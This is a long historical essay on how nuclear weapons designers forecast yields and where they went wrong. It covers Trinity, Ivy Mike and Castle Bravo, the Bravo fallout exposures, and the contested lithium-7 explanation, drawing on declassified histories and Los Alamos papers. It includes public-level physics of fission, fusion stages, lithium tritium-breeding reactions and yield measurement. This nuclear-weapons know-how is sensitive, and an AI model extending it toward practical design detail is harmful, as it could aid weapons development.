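# Castle Bravo and other cases where weapons designers misjudged their own devices

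## How designers predict a bomb's yield

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded an experimental hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb released about 15 megatons, some two and a half times what its designers had thought most likely, and radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands. Bravo is the best-known case of weapons designers misjudging their own device, but in some other cases the yield was far lower than the designers expected. Nuclear tests are useful for studying how well the makers of a new device can predict what it will do, because designers usually recorded a predicted yield before a test and measured the actual yield afterward.

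A nuclear bomb's yield is the energy its explosion releases. Physicists give it as the weight of TNT that would release the same energy, in kilotons (kt, thousands of tons) or megatons (Mt, millions of tons). One kiloton is about 4.2 trillion joules. In *Explosion analysis from images*, Díaz (2020) used videos posted online to estimate that the explosion that wrecked the port of Beirut in August 2020 released roughly 0.6 kt, give or take 0.3 kt.

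### Fission, fusion and the two-stage bomb

In a fission bomb, a neutron splits a uranium or plutonium nucleus, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which split other nuclei. The heat of this chain reaction soon blows the material apart and stops the reaction, so the yield depends on how many nuclei split before then. The number of fissions grows exponentially, so the last few generations of neutrons produce nearly all the energy. A small error in predicting when the material will fly apart therefore causes a large error in the predicted yield.

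In fusion, by contrast, light nuclei merge into heavier ones. The physicist Kenneth Ford, who worked on the first hydrogen bomb as a graduate student, explains in the National Security Archive's *New Memoir by Participant in U.S. H-Bomb Program* (2015) that a fission chain reaction needs no heat and can run through a whole lump of material almost at once. Fusion fuel, he says, "burns". It needs an enormous temperature, and the reaction spreads from one place to the next, as a fire does.

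A fission bomb can supply that temperature, so a hydrogen bomb has two stages. The fission stage, or primary, explodes first, and its radiation compresses and heats a separate charge of fusion fuel, the secondary. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam set out this idea in 1951 at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that had designed the first atomic bombs. The fuel can be deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that needs elaborate refrigeration to stay liquid, or lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and deuterium that is solid at room temperature and produces more fuel as it burns. Designers have to predict the behavior of both stages, and a wrong answer about the primary spoils the calculation for the secondary.

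### From nuclear data to a number

To predict a bomb's yield, designers start with measured nuclear data, especially cross sections. A cross section measures how likely a nuclear reaction is, in units called barns. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, used a fission cross section of 10 barns for uranium-235, but the modern value for fast neutrons is 1.2 barns. The error made their estimate of the critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction, more than seventy times too small (Chadwick 2021, *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*).

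Uncertainties in the main nuclear data often exceeded 25 to 50 percent at the start of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, but by 1945 measurement had often reduced them to below 5 to 10 percent. Many of the early measurements of this cross section were too high, however, and averaging doesn't remove an error that the measurements share. Chadwick also found that the project's first estimates of critical mass were close to the final ones by luck. The cross sections in use were too high and the number of neutrons per fission was too low, and the two mistakes cancelled.

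Measurements of fusion came a little later. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) traces the first measurements of the reaction between deuterium and tritium (a still heavier form of hydrogen) to Purdue University in 1943 and then to Los Alamos. The Los Alamos work revealed a resonance that makes the reaction a hundred times more likely at the energies that matter, so an estimate of the rate that left it out would have been too low by that factor.

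Designers next need equations of state, which relate a substance's pressure, density and temperature. Inside a bomb, all three far exceed what an ordinary laboratory press or furnace can produce, and metals flow like liquids. Designers therefore have to extrapolate from smaller experiments and from theory, and an error shifts the predicted moment when the material breaks apart. In late 1944 and early 1945, Los Alamos staff ran hundreds of experiments on implosion, in which high explosives squeeze a core of fissile material until it can sustain a runaway chain reaction. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021), Hans Bethe and Richard Feynman also worked out a formula for the share of the core that would fission.

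The equations for how neutrons spread through a bomb had no simple solution on paper, so in 1943 Los Alamos set up a group of human computers, many of them wives of the scientists, to solve them numerically on desk calculators. A typical problem took between part of a day and a few days. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) describes how the theorists simplified their problems to keep up with the pace of the war. By April 1944 the laboratory also had a punched-card facility, which *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) ranks among the most advanced of its time. Simplifications can introduce errors, and so can omissions, because a calculation cannot account for a reaction left out of its equations.

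Designers can check their calculations against past tests and adjust the least certain quantities until the results match the measured yields. This helps a great deal when the new device resembles the old ones, but it can also mislead them, because an adjustment may hide two errors that cancel in one design but not in the next. Sometimes designers have little test data to use. Before the first atomic bomb, there had been no nuclear tests, only a rehearsal with about 100 tons of TNT to calibrate the instruments.

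Designers predict a most probable yield, which is their best single estimate, and give some statement of how far off it might be. For safety planning, the most important figure is the upper-limit yield, the largest that the designers think possible. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, reports that the task force's rule for the 1954 test series was to protect people against the upper limit and "things" against the most probable yield. The upper limit is harder to get right because it has to allow for mistakes that the designers don't know they have made.

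### Why a ratio

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is its factor error, which is the actual yield divided by the predicted yield, or the inverse if the device fell short. A device that yields 15 Mt against a forecast of 6 Mt has a factor error of 2.5, as does one that yields 6 kt against a forecast of 15 kt. Subtraction would make the first miss look a thousand times worse, though the designers understood both devices equally badly. Percentages treat misses unevenly, because a device can fall short by at most 100 percent but overshoot by any amount.

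The ratio of actual to predicted yield measures how well designers understood the device, not how much damage it did. The distance at which a blast wave reaches a given pressure grows only with the cube root of the yield, so a bomb 2.5 times as strong as expected produces that pressure about 36 percent farther away.

### Measuring the result

Whoever holds the test site can film the fireball. For a short while its radius *R* at time *t* depends on almost nothing except the energy *E* of the explosion and the density of the air *ρ*, and these quantities fit together in only one way that gets the units right:

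*E* = *k* × *ρ* × *R*⁵ / *t*²

Here *k* is a number close to 1 for air. High-speed film provides the radius and time needed to calculate the energy. The British physicist Geoffrey Taylor used this method to estimate the yield of the first atomic explosion at 16.8 kt. *Revisiting Taylor and the Trinity Test* (2024) compares his figure with later ones. The method's weakness is that the yield depends on the fifth power of the radius, so a radius 5 percent too large gives a yield 28 percent too high.

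*On the Symmetry of Blast Waves* (2021) calls the accuracy of Taylor's estimate remarkable and says the true yield was still a closely guarded secret at the time. Díaz points out that Taylor had taken part in the Manhattan Project and that the yield was public knowledge by the time his analysis appeared in 1950. His accuracy is therefore less impressive than it would have been in a blind estimate.

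Radiochemistry, the other standard method, works from the debris. Chemists count the plutonium atoms left over in a sample, and they count fission fragments to find how many atoms split. Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, set out the reasoning:

efficiency = atoms split / (atoms split + atoms left over)

The yield from plutonium is the efficiency multiplied by the mass of plutonium in the bomb and by 18.2 kt, the energy each kilogram releases if all of it fissions. The method needs only the ratio of fission fragments to plutonium, so a small sample is enough if it holds the two in the same proportion as the whole cloud. That condition is hard to meet because different elements condense out of a cooling fireball at different times. In 1945 the measured efficiency varied by about 20 percent from one sample to another.

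### Trinity, 1945

Trinity, the first nuclear test, was held in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, which reproduces the laboratory's own history, reports that as late as 10 July the official forecast put the most probable yield at 4,000 tons. The test plans covered yields from 100 to 10,000 tons, and the safety provisions allowed for up to 20,000.

The scientists also ran a betting pool. Teller took 45,000 tons. Oppenheimer, the director, reputedly picked 200, although *Science Musings* (1992), following the historian Richard Rhodes, gives 300 for Oppenheimer and 8,000 for Bethe. George Kistiakowsky, the chemist in charge of the explosives, guessed about 1,000 tons and said later, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, that he had "absolutely no confidence" in the physicists' yield calculations. Norman Ramsey reportedly bet on zero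 at one point. Isidor Rabi won with 18,000 tons. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Trinity*, he arrived late and bought the last number available.

Enrico Fermi made the first estimate after the Trinity explosion. He dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed and judged from their movement that the yield was 10 kt. *Fermi at Trinity* (2021) treats this as a lower bound, about 40 percent of the modern value. Radiochemistry then gave about 18 kt. The US government later adopted 21 kt, which seems to come from a 1963 reassessment that used data from similar bombs tested at Bikini in 1946. Selby and colleagues distrust the use of the Bikini data because the test conditions differed so much.

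Their own figure, from 2021, is 24.8 kt, plus or minus 2. The fission fragments that chemists counted in 1945 decayed long ago into stable atoms, which remain in the glass that the fireball made from the desert sand. These atoms shift the natural mix of isotopes by a few hundredths of a percent, which modern instruments can detect. The team analysed thirteen pieces of the glass. The table compares the forecasts with their result.

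| Forecast | Tons of TNT | Factor error against 24.8 kt |
|---|---|---|
| Rabi | 18,000 | 1.4 |
| Teller | 45,000 | 1.8 |
| Bethe | 8,000 | 3.1 |
| Official most probable yield | 4,000 | 6.2 |
| Kistiakowsky | about 1,000 | about 25 |
| Oppenheimer | 200 | 124 |

Bethe's guess missed by about 17 kt and Teller's by 20, but Teller's was clearly closer by ratio. Rabi's win is not evidence of skill. The pool mainly shows that people who knew the device well could differ by a factor of more than 200 in their guesses.

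The official forecast of 4,000 tons matters more. It was too low by a factor of 4.5 on the first radiochemical figure and 6.2 on the latest, which also exceeds the 20,000 tons that the safety provisions allowed for. The forecast was probably low partly because it combined two questions, how much a good implosion would yield and whether the implosion would be good. The designers had reason to doubt that it would be. Two days before Trinity, a trial implosion without plutonium seemed to show that the design would fail, until Bethe reanalyzed the data and concluded that it would most likely work.

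### Ivy Mike, 1952

The first full test of the two-stage idea, Ivy Mike, took place on 1 November 1952 at Eniwetok Atoll, also in the Marshall Islands. Kunkle and Ristvet give the forecast as 10 Mt if the device worked as its designers intended, with an outside possibility of 50 Mt. The 10 Mt forecast was a huge extrapolation, more than forty times the 225 kt released by the largest explosion before 1952, a 1951 experiment called George. Mike yielded 10.4 Mt, a factor error of 1.04.

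On those numbers the forecast was very good, but there were other forecasts for Mike. On 10 June 1952 a conference met at Los Alamos to plan the evacuation of the atoll. Joint Task Force 132's *Report of Evacuation Plans Conference* (1952) records an expected yield of 4 to 5 Mt and a "reasonably possible maximum" of 10 Mt. The report lists anything higher as a remote possibility, and the actual yield was just above 10 Mt. An annex to the same report appears to put the likely yield at 5 to 10 Mt, with a very small chance of 50 Mt.

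In *Author clarifies credit for H-bomb calculations*, Ford (2015) remembers yet another predicted yield, 7 Mt. Ford's group at Princeton calculated how the fusion fuel would burn, while Los Alamos handled the primary and the compression of the fuel. The final runs, which produced the 7 Mt figure, took months of night shifts on a government machine in Washington. It had 3 kilobytes of memory, and Ford thinks it was probably the best computer in the world at the time.

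The factor error for Mike is 1.04, about 1.5, or between 2.1 and 2.6, depending on the forecast used. Even the worst of the three forecasts was much more accurate than the official one for Trinity, and it was good for an entirely new kind of device. The 1.04 comes from the 10 Mt figure, which dates from the winter before the test and seems more like a design target than the result of a finished calculation. Its close match to the actual yield was probably partly luck.

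Mike was too big to use as a weapon, weighing some 80,000 pounds and filling a three-storey building. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) notes that much of this bulk was due to its liquid fuel, which had to be kept extremely cold. A bomb that an aircraft could carry needed a solid fuel, lithium deuteride, and the designers had no data from Mike on how that would burn at full scale.

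## What was predicted for Castle Bravo, and what happened

On 12 August 1953, nine months after Ivy Mike, the Soviet Union tested a half-megaton device that burned solid fusion fuel. It had about a twentieth of Mike's yield, but Soviet engineers could build it as a bomb that an aircraft could carry. The United States did not yet have a hydrogen bomb of that kind. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Castle*, an online history of the American test series that followed, the Soviets had also started building plants to enrich lithium for fusion fuel first. The first American plant was just starting up that August.

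The United States responded with the Emergency Capability Program, which the president ordered to produce a deliverable hydrogen bomb as early as possible. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the program changed the purpose of Operation Castle, a series of Pacific tests planned for the spring of 1954, from evaluating experimental devices to showing which designs the country could rush into production. The military had already taken two of the designs into emergency service untested. Bravo was the first shot of the series, and some scientists, senators and generals in Washington thought the future of the free world might depend on it.

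*Castle Bravo at 60* (Wellerstein, 2014) calls Bravo the first American test of a deliverable hydrogen bomb, while Kunkle and Ristvet insist that the device was an experiment and not a weapon. Both descriptions are partly right. Work on a bomb derived from the device began within four weeks of the test, but the device lacked the safety features of a production weapon, and its main purpose was to provide data. Joint Task Force Seven's *Report of Commander, Task Group 7.1* lists three aims for Castle: to fire the devices, to measure their effects, and to collect enough diagnostic data to explain each device's success or failure.

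The task force chose where and how to test Bravo so that it could make those measurements. Builders dredged an artificial islet on the reef at Bikini and joined it by a causeway to a nearby island, where the recording instruments stood. Airless pipes ran along the causeway so that radiation from the device could reach the instruments unobstructed, and mirrors on towers relayed images of the early fireball. Planners had considered dropping some of the Castle devices from aircraft, but a device that landed off target would have spoiled the measurements. When the United States first dropped a megaton weapon, in 1956, the bomb missed by about four miles and nearly all the diagnostic data were lost.

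In *We Were Trapped By Radioactive Fallout* (Clark and Cahn, 1957), John Clark, who commanded the party that fired Bravo, recalls finding a helium leak in one of the optical experiments on the afternoon before the shot. The test could not go ahead without that experiment, so he put off arming the bomb for seven hours to save the remaining gas.

### The published forecasts

Bravo released 15 Mt, about a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and it remains the largest American nuclear explosion. Writers disagree about what the designers had expected.

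The lowest predicted yield, 5 Mt, appears in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about the Large Hadron Collider that uses Bravo as an example of an incomplete model. Wellerstein and the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) both give 6 Mt. Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose scientists designed the device, gives 6 to 7 Mt in its magazine. Two other accounts give only a ratio. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024), by the Los Alamos physicists Bates and Chadwick, puts the actual yield at roughly twice the calculated figure, and Clark puts it at almost twice the prediction.

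| Most probable yield | Given by | Factor error against 15 Mt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 Mt | *The Black Hole Case* | 3.0 |
| 6 Mt | National Security Archive, Wellerstein, Nuclear Weapon Archive | 2.5 |
| 6 to 7 Mt | Los Alamos National Laboratory | 2.1 to 2.5 |
| About 7.5 Mt (implied) | Bates and Chadwick | about 2 |
| About 8 Mt (implied) | Clark and Cahn | just under 2 |

The 6 Mt figure has the best support. Nuclear Weapon Archive reproduces a January 1954 schedule of the Castle shots, which lists Bravo at 6 Mt with a range of 4 to 8 Mt. None of the other figures is backed by a document from before the test. "Twice" may be a round number or refer to a different calculation, since the designers of Ivy Mike had also produced more than one forecast.

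The forecast was proportionally closer than the official one for Trinity, whichever of these figures is used. But Bravo's yield exceeded the 6-megaton figure by 9 megatons, nearly the yield of Ivy Mike.

### The upper limit

Kunkle and Ristvet, who went through the task force's messages, call it a legend that Bravo's yield took everyone by surprise. The task force's scientific staff had asked the designers at Los Alamos for an upper limit on the yield. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific task group, was still pressing them for an official statement in December 1953.

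The answer went by radiotelegram to Ogle and to Alvin Graves, the scientific director, on 18 February 1954, eleven days before the test. It gave an upper limit on the yield "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". This limit was about as large as Bravo's actual yield. The message also gave the designers' final estimate of the most probable yield, which was substantially lower. Kunkle and Ristvet do not print either number.

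The task force's rule was to protect people against the upper limit and "things" against the most probable yield. If a device greatly exceeded its forecast, the task force might lose buildings and instruments, but the explosion should not kill anyone. Protecting everything against the upper limit would have been hard anyway, because many instruments had to be close to the device.

In December, without waiting for the telegram, Ogle ordered that aircraft distances and other measures to protect people be based on his own upper limit for the yield, which was higher than 15 Mt. Task Group 7.4's *Report of Conference* (1954), a memorandum from the task force's air group, describes a meeting on 20 February that fixed the aircraft's final positions. The planners placed the aircraft for a yield of 20 Mt, except for two "effects" aircraft, which were to measure what the explosion did to a bomber in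 flight. Task Group 7.4 apparently placed those two for 12 Mt.

These choices greatly affected how much heat the crews were exposed to. At a fixed distance, the heat reaching an aircraft rises roughly in proportion to the yield. An aircraft placed for 20 Mt therefore received about three quarters of the planned heat, and one placed for 12 Mt received about 25 percent more than planned. If the planners had used the most probable yield of 6 Mt, the aircraft would have received two and a half times the planned heat. Kunkle and Ristvet think Ogle's caution may have prevented deaths.

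Nuclear Weapon Archive instead treats 8 Mt, the top of the January range, as the largest yield the designers thought possible, which would mean that Bravo nearly doubled their maximum. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at the defense agency that published their history, so both had some reason to defend the test's planners. But the air group's memorandum, written before the test, supports their account. Nobody would have placed aircraft for 20 Mt if 8 Mt had been the accepted maximum.

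The January ranges were also poor upper limits for the rest of the series. The task force later fired five of the devices on that schedule, and four gave yields outside their ranges, three above and one below. Most likely the ranges covered only the yields the designers thought probable, while the telegram included those they could not rule out.

The people who planned for safety were therefore not taken completely by surprise, though most others may well have been. The telegram was addressed to only two men in a task force of more than 10,000. Even Graves and Ogle had no reason to expect 15 Mt, since the designers had told them not to. Clark, writing three years later, took the error calmly and called it "not incompatible with a totally new weapon".

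The designers' best estimate was wrong, but their upper limit roughly held. They deserve credit for that, though the yield was at or very near the limit. If 15 Mt really was the most they thought possible, the result suggests that their calculation was wrong somewhere and that the next device might exceed its limit. Ivy Mike's planners had left more room, allowing for an outside possibility of five times the expected yield. Ogle's higher limit also left some room.

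### The morning of 1 March

The task force moved all but nine of the men at Bikini onto ships and sent the ships out of the lagoon before the firing party armed the device. The nine stayed on the atoll, in a concrete bunker on the island of Eneu, about twenty miles from the device. Some planners had argued for firing the device from farther away. The builders had made the bunker strong enough for the expected blast, sealed it against a wave at least five feet high, and heaped coral sand on most of its roof.

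The device exploded at 6.45 am. *Castle Series, 1954*, the official history of the tests (Martin and Rowland, 1982), describes a fireball that grew to nearly three miles across within seconds and left a crater about a mile wide in the reef. In the bunker, Clark radioed Graves to ask how it had gone. "It's a good one," Graves answered. Less than twenty seconds after the explosion the whole building began to rock in a way Clark had never felt in an earthquake, and a second ground shock followed. The air blast came about a minute later. The concrete creaked but held, although water from the lagoon shot up through the pipes.

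The blast did far more harm to equipment. It flattened the wooden buildings on Eneu, a few yards from the bunker. It also badly damaged the light temporary buildings at an evacuated camp on another island, about fourteen miles from the explosion, where an electrical fault started a fire that destroyed much of the scientific equipment. A mile and a half from the device, it blew a twenty-ton door through a concrete instrument bunker and against the back wall. These losses are roughly what one would expect under the rule on people and things when a device exceeds its most probable yield but not its upper limit.

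Fallout then reached the men in the bunker. About a quarter of an hour after the explosion, they went outside to look at the cloud, and the reading on Clark's Geiger counter began to climb. The wind was supposed to carry the fallout in almost the opposite direction. They went back inside and moved from room to room until they found one where the reading was only 10 milliroentgens an hour, because the builders had piled more sand above it. (A roentgen is a unit of radiation exposure, and Clark gives about 450 as a dose that might kill.) The air conditioning was drawing in fallout, so they turned it off, and then the generator failed. They waited in the heat and the dark, eating army rations.

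Accounts differ on how high the radiation was outside. An hour after the explosion, Clark held his counter out of the door at arm's length and read 40 roentgens an hour. Martin and Rowland give 250 for the same time. Radiation from fresh fallout drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in its age, so by late afternoon a reading of 250 would have fallen to about 15, and one of 40 to about 2. Clark measured about 20 shortly before he left, which fits the higher figure much better. His first reading may have been low because the building shielded the counter or because fallout was still coming down.

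The sand and concrete cut the radiation by a factor of about 4,000, going by Clark's two readings, or about 7,000, going by Martin and Rowland's figures, which include 0.035 roentgens an hour inside the bunker. The sand was there to protect against stray fallout, although the fallout was forecast to go elsewhere. Without the sand or some other shelter, a day on Eneu could have killed all nine men. Clark remembered helicopters rescuing them at about 5.30 pm, with the men wrapped in bed sheets to keep the dust off. Martin and Rowland, working from archives, say the rescue was over by 12.30.

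Before dawn, the radiation safety office advised moving the fleet from 30 nautical miles away to 50. The smaller and slower ships were ordered out, while the larger ones stayed closer to keep in radio contact with the bunker. The ships were far enough away to escape serious harm from the blast, but at about 8 am something like gritty white snow began to fall on them. The crew of the aircraft carrier *Bairoko*, 31 nautical miles from the explosion, closed the ventilation and turned on a washdown system that sprayed the decks. The task force ordered the affected ships south.

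These measures protected the men below decks well. At 9 am the average reading on the *Bairoko*'s open decks was 0.5 roentgens an hour, but the ship's captain reported that readings in the engine spaces never went above 0.008. But on the *Bairoko* and the destroyer *Philip*, 37 men who had been on deck or near ventilation blowers developed small radiation burns, all of which healed. Some others in the task force received much larger doses. The badges of three sailors from the Bikini boat pool showed 85 to 95 roentgens, while the limit for the operation was 3.9.

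An upper limit on yield could not protect anyone from a mistake about fallout, and the islanders and fishermen to the east had no bunkers or washdown systems. For the remaining tests at Bikini, the task force left the bunker empty and fired the devices by radio from its command ship.

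## Why the yield was so high: the lithium-7 explanation and its rejection

For decades the usual explanation of Bravo's yield was that the designers had overlooked a reaction in their fuel. Most of the physics in that explanation is correct, but in 2024, after Los Alamos had recalculated the test with modern methods, Bates and Chadwick called it false as an explanation of the bad forecast. Lithium has two stable isotopes, forms of the element with different numbers of neutrons. About 40 percent of the lithium in Bravo was lithium-6, the isotope the designers were counting on. The rest was lithium-7, which they supposedly treated as inert. In the explosion the lithium-7 made fusion fuel too, and the yield came out far above the forecast.

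### Two ways to make tritium

Deuterium fuses far more readily with tritium than with itself, but lithium deuteride contains no tritium. The lithium supplies it during the explosion, when neutrons strike it. Physicists give the energy of such reactions in millions of electronvolts (MeV), a unit suited to single nuclei. Lithium-6 takes part in a cycle of two steps:

neutron + lithium-6 → helium-4 + tritium + 4.8 MeV

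deuterium + tritium → helium-4 + neutron + 17.6 MeV

The first step uses up a neutron and the second releases one, so the cycle can repeat. Each round consumes one lithium-6 nucleus and one deuterium nucleus and releases 22.4 MeV.

Neutrons of any speed can trigger the lithium-6 reaction, but slow ones are the most likely to. The cross section is 938 barns for very slow neutrons and falls steeply as the neutrons get faster, apart from a peak of about 3 barns at 0.24 MeV.

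Lithium-7 behaves differently:

neutron + lithium-7 → helium-4 + tritium + slower neutron − 2.5 MeV

The minus sign means that the reaction absorbs energy, which the incoming neutron must supply. The neutron needs about 2.8 MeV, slightly more than the reaction absorbs, because some of its energy goes into moving the particles forward together. Most fission neutrons are too slow, but a neutron from deuterium-tritium fusion carries about 14 MeV, which is more than enough.

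The lithium-7 reaction leaves a free neutron, which can slow down and then make tritium from lithium-6. One fast neutron can therefore produce two tritium nuclei, one from each isotope. This is why engineers who design fusion power plants, which will have to make their own tritium, value lithium-7.

### What the account has in its favor

If the designers left out the lithium-7 reaction, their calculation treated some 60 percent of the lithium as inert. Bates and Chadwick note that at a neutron energy of 14 MeV, lithium-7 makes about ten times as much tritium as lithium-6 does. More tritium leads to more fusion, which releases more fast neutrons. These make still more tritium and also split uranium elsewhere in the bomb, so leaving out the reaction could have led the designers to greatly underestimate the yield.

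The designers also knew much less about lithium-7 than about lithium-6. Physicists had identified the lithium-6 reaction in 1935, and by 1937 they had a cross section for slow neutrons within about 4 percent of the modern one. *Introduction to Special Issue on the Early History of Nuclear Fusion* (Chadwick and Reed, 2024) reproduces a letter of July 1942 in which Oppenheimer already asked for the lithium-6 cross section at about 0.1 MeV. Los Alamos found the peak in that cross section in 1944, on its first attempt, at nearly the right energy and height. To study lithium-7 in the same way, physicists needed a source of 14 MeV neutrons, and few laboratories had one. Serious interest in how either isotope responds to neutrons of that energy began only in 1953.

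The published measurements seem to fit the lithium-7 explanation well. On 1 March 1954, the day of the test, a journal published an estimate by G. M. Frye of Los Alamos that the cross section for making tritium from lithium-7 with 14 MeV neutrons was 50 millibarns (mb). His figure covered only one of the reaction's possible routes. In July R. G. Thomas, also at Los Alamos, put the total at 325 ± 75 mb. The modern value is 302 mb.

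Late in 1954 another Los Alamos physicist, M. E. Wyman, checked Thomas's estimate by a more direct method. He exposed lithium to a known number of neutrons, extracted the tritium, counted its radioactive decays, and got about 300 mb. The best available figure had risen sixfold within months of a test that gave two and a half times its expected yield, and people understandably connected the two.

But the same dates suggest that the reaction was known before Bravo. Frye must have written his paper before the test, so at least one physicist at Los Alamos had already seen tritium coming from lithium-7. The laboratory had also issued a report in 1953 on the neutrons that come out when 14 MeV neutrons strike each isotope. Bates and Chadwick think that physicists should have expected the reaction from what they already knew about how lithium-7 breaks up when it absorbs energy. Thomas relied mostly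 on existing measurements. Much of the evidence for a good estimate was therefore available before Bravo, though nobody seems to have put it together in time.

### Harold Agnew's recollection

The story appears in internal Los Alamos documents and popular histories. Bates and Chadwick cite Bruce Tarter's history of the Livermore weapons laboratory and especially *Dark Sun*, Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, which quotes Harold Agnew. Agnew was the project engineer for another device in the Castle series and directed Los Alamos from 1970 to 1979. Rhodes interviewed him for the book in May 1994, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has made the transcript public as *Harold Agnew's Interview (1994)*.

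Agnew said that a group under Louis Rosen had measured the lithium cross sections with an inadequate technique. He told Rhodes that they did not know "that on lithium-7, there was an (n, 2n) reaction", and that this was why Bravo's yield was far too high. In an (n,2n) reaction, a nucleus takes in one neutron and releases two. This turns lithium-7 into lithium-6, which can then make tritium as usual.

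That reaction exists, but it differs from the one in the usual account. It absorbs about 7 MeV, makes no tritium directly, and is much rarer than the other reaction at 14 MeV. The reaction Frye and Thomas studied is written (n,n′t): a neutron goes in, and a slower neutron comes out along with a triton, the nucleus of tritium. Agnew probably confused the two after forty years. Some popular versions also get the isotope wrong. The Brookings Institution's page on Castle Bravo attributes the surprise to an unexpectedly large contribution from fuel with 40 percent lithium-6, although lithium-6 was the isotope everyone expected to contribute.

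Agnew's memory of other details was also shaky. He asked Rhodes whether Bravo had yielded fifteen megatons or ten. He blamed Rosen's method because he thought it missed the slower neutrons. The method recorded the tracks that protons leave in photographic emulsion after neutrons hit them. But Bates and Chadwick report that emulsion could measure the number of neutrons to within about 12 percent, and they credit it with much of the later improvement in the lithium-7 data.

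He also used the story to defend basic research. When officials in Washington asked why a weapons laboratory was spending its money on it, he cited Bravo as an example of how designers get their bombs wrong without good basic physics. That doesn't make the story untrue, but it helps explain why it lasted. The story has a clear moral, and writers in other fields, including AI, have since borrowed it.

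A second participant, Marshall Rosenbluth, had given Rhodes a similar explanation the day before. He had worked on the theory of the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos and watched Bravo from a ship, though by 1954 he was no longer really working on bombs. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Marshall Rosenbluth’s Interview*, he at first blames only "another bit of physics", and Rhodes then suggests lithium. Rosenbluth says that "nobody thought of" one aspect of how lithium interacts, and that the yield was therefore about twice what they expected. He does not go into detail because he is unsure what is still secret.

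The two interviews are good evidence that people at Los Alamos believed the lithium-7 explanation, but much weaker evidence that it was right. Neither man described a calculation of how much of the yield came from lithium-7, and both may have picked up the explanation from colleagues.

### The modern calculations

Los Alamos has since made that calculation with its current weapons codes, the computer programs that simulate a nuclear explosion. Bates and Chadwick report that lithium-7 reactions in the simulations "did not contribute very significantly to the yield of Bravo". Because this contradicted the old account, which they call folklore, they asked Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the second American weapons design laboratory, to check the result. Peter Rambo ran Livermore's own codes on the same problem and got similar results.

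Bates and Chadwick accept that the data were poor and that the known cross section changed by a factor of more than six between March and July 1954. They describe the treatment of lithium-7 in the calculations of the time as very crude. But a large error in an input causes a large error in the result only if the result depends strongly on that input. To account for the whole gap between 6 Mt and 15 Mt, lithium-7 would have had to be responsible for 9 Mt, or 60 percent of the yield. If it was responsible for only a little, the designers could have ignored it and still made a fairly good forecast.

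They do not explain why lithium-7 mattered so little. Part of the reason is probably that neutrons lose energy quickly when they collide with light nuclei. Once a neutron drops below about 2.8 MeV, it can no longer make tritium from lithium-7, but it becomes increasingly likely to make it from lithium-6 as it slows. The peak in the lithium-6 cross section is about ten times as high as the lithium-7 cross section at 14 MeV. The designers had measured lithium-6 well and included it.

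Bates and Chadwick can only speculate about the real cause. They suggest that other parts of the calculation were deficient, "perhaps in the material equations of state". This is plausible, since the designers had to extrapolate these equations far beyond laboratory conditions, but they offer no specific evidence for it. Weapons development moved so fast in the mid-1950s that few documents explain how the designers resolved the discrepancy, and Bates and Chadwick think the true reason may never be fully understood.

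Outsiders cannot check any of this directly. The published paper gives no figure for lithium-7's share of the yield, and "not very significantly" could mean 2 percent or 20. It also doesn't report how close the modern codes come to 15 Mt, and it cites an internal Los Alamos report for the calculations. *An academic approach* (Spivey 2026) lists the papers from the same historical project, which the laboratory published in a classified journal, *Weapons Review Letters*. They include a longer paper by Bates and four colleagues on lithium-7 and "the puzzle of the Castle Bravo prediction", and Rambo's "An Investigation of the Bravo Surprise". Readers need permission and a security clearance to see these papers.

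There are other reasons for some caution. Chadwick guest-edited the journal issue in which the open paper appeared, and he has been in charge of simulation and computing at Los Alamos since May 2024. The Livermore check is not wholly independent either, because both laboratories have developed their codes against many of the same test results, so the two sets of codes could share an error.

Still, the rejection deserves a lot of weight. Modern codes use far better data than the designers had in 1954, and two laboratories with a long rivalry got similar answers. Bates and Chadwick also had little to gain from rejecting the old story, since both work on nuclear data and the story made nuclear data look very important. No rebuttal seems to have been published by late 2026, but this is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because few people who could test the claim are free to publish their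 results.

### Romeo, Union and Yankee

The lithium-7 account can be tested without a security clearance. The Castle series included three other large devices that burned lithium deuteride, and their fuel contained very different amounts of lithium-7. If lithium-7 caused Bravo's unexpectedly high yield, a device with hardly any of it should have had roughly the yield forecast for it.

The table gives the task force's forecasts from February 1954, before the series began, and from its revised April schedule. The yields come from Martin and Rowland. The factor errors in the last column compare the yields with the February forecasts.

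| Shot | Lithium-6 in the lithium | February forecast | Revised forecast | Yield | Factor error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo, 1 March | 40% | 6 Mt | none | 15 Mt | 2.5 |
| Romeo, 27 March | 7.5% (natural lithium) | 4 Mt | 8 Mt | 11 Mt | 2.8 |
| Union, 26 April | 95% | 3 to 4 Mt | 5 to 10 Mt | 6.9 Mt | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| Yankee, 5 May | 40% | none for this device | 9.5 Mt | 13.5 Mt | none |

Yankee has no February forecast because the task force had planned to fire a different device, which used liquid deuterium. After Bravo showed that solid fuel worked, the task force substituted a version of the Romeo device with the same lithium mixture as Bravo.

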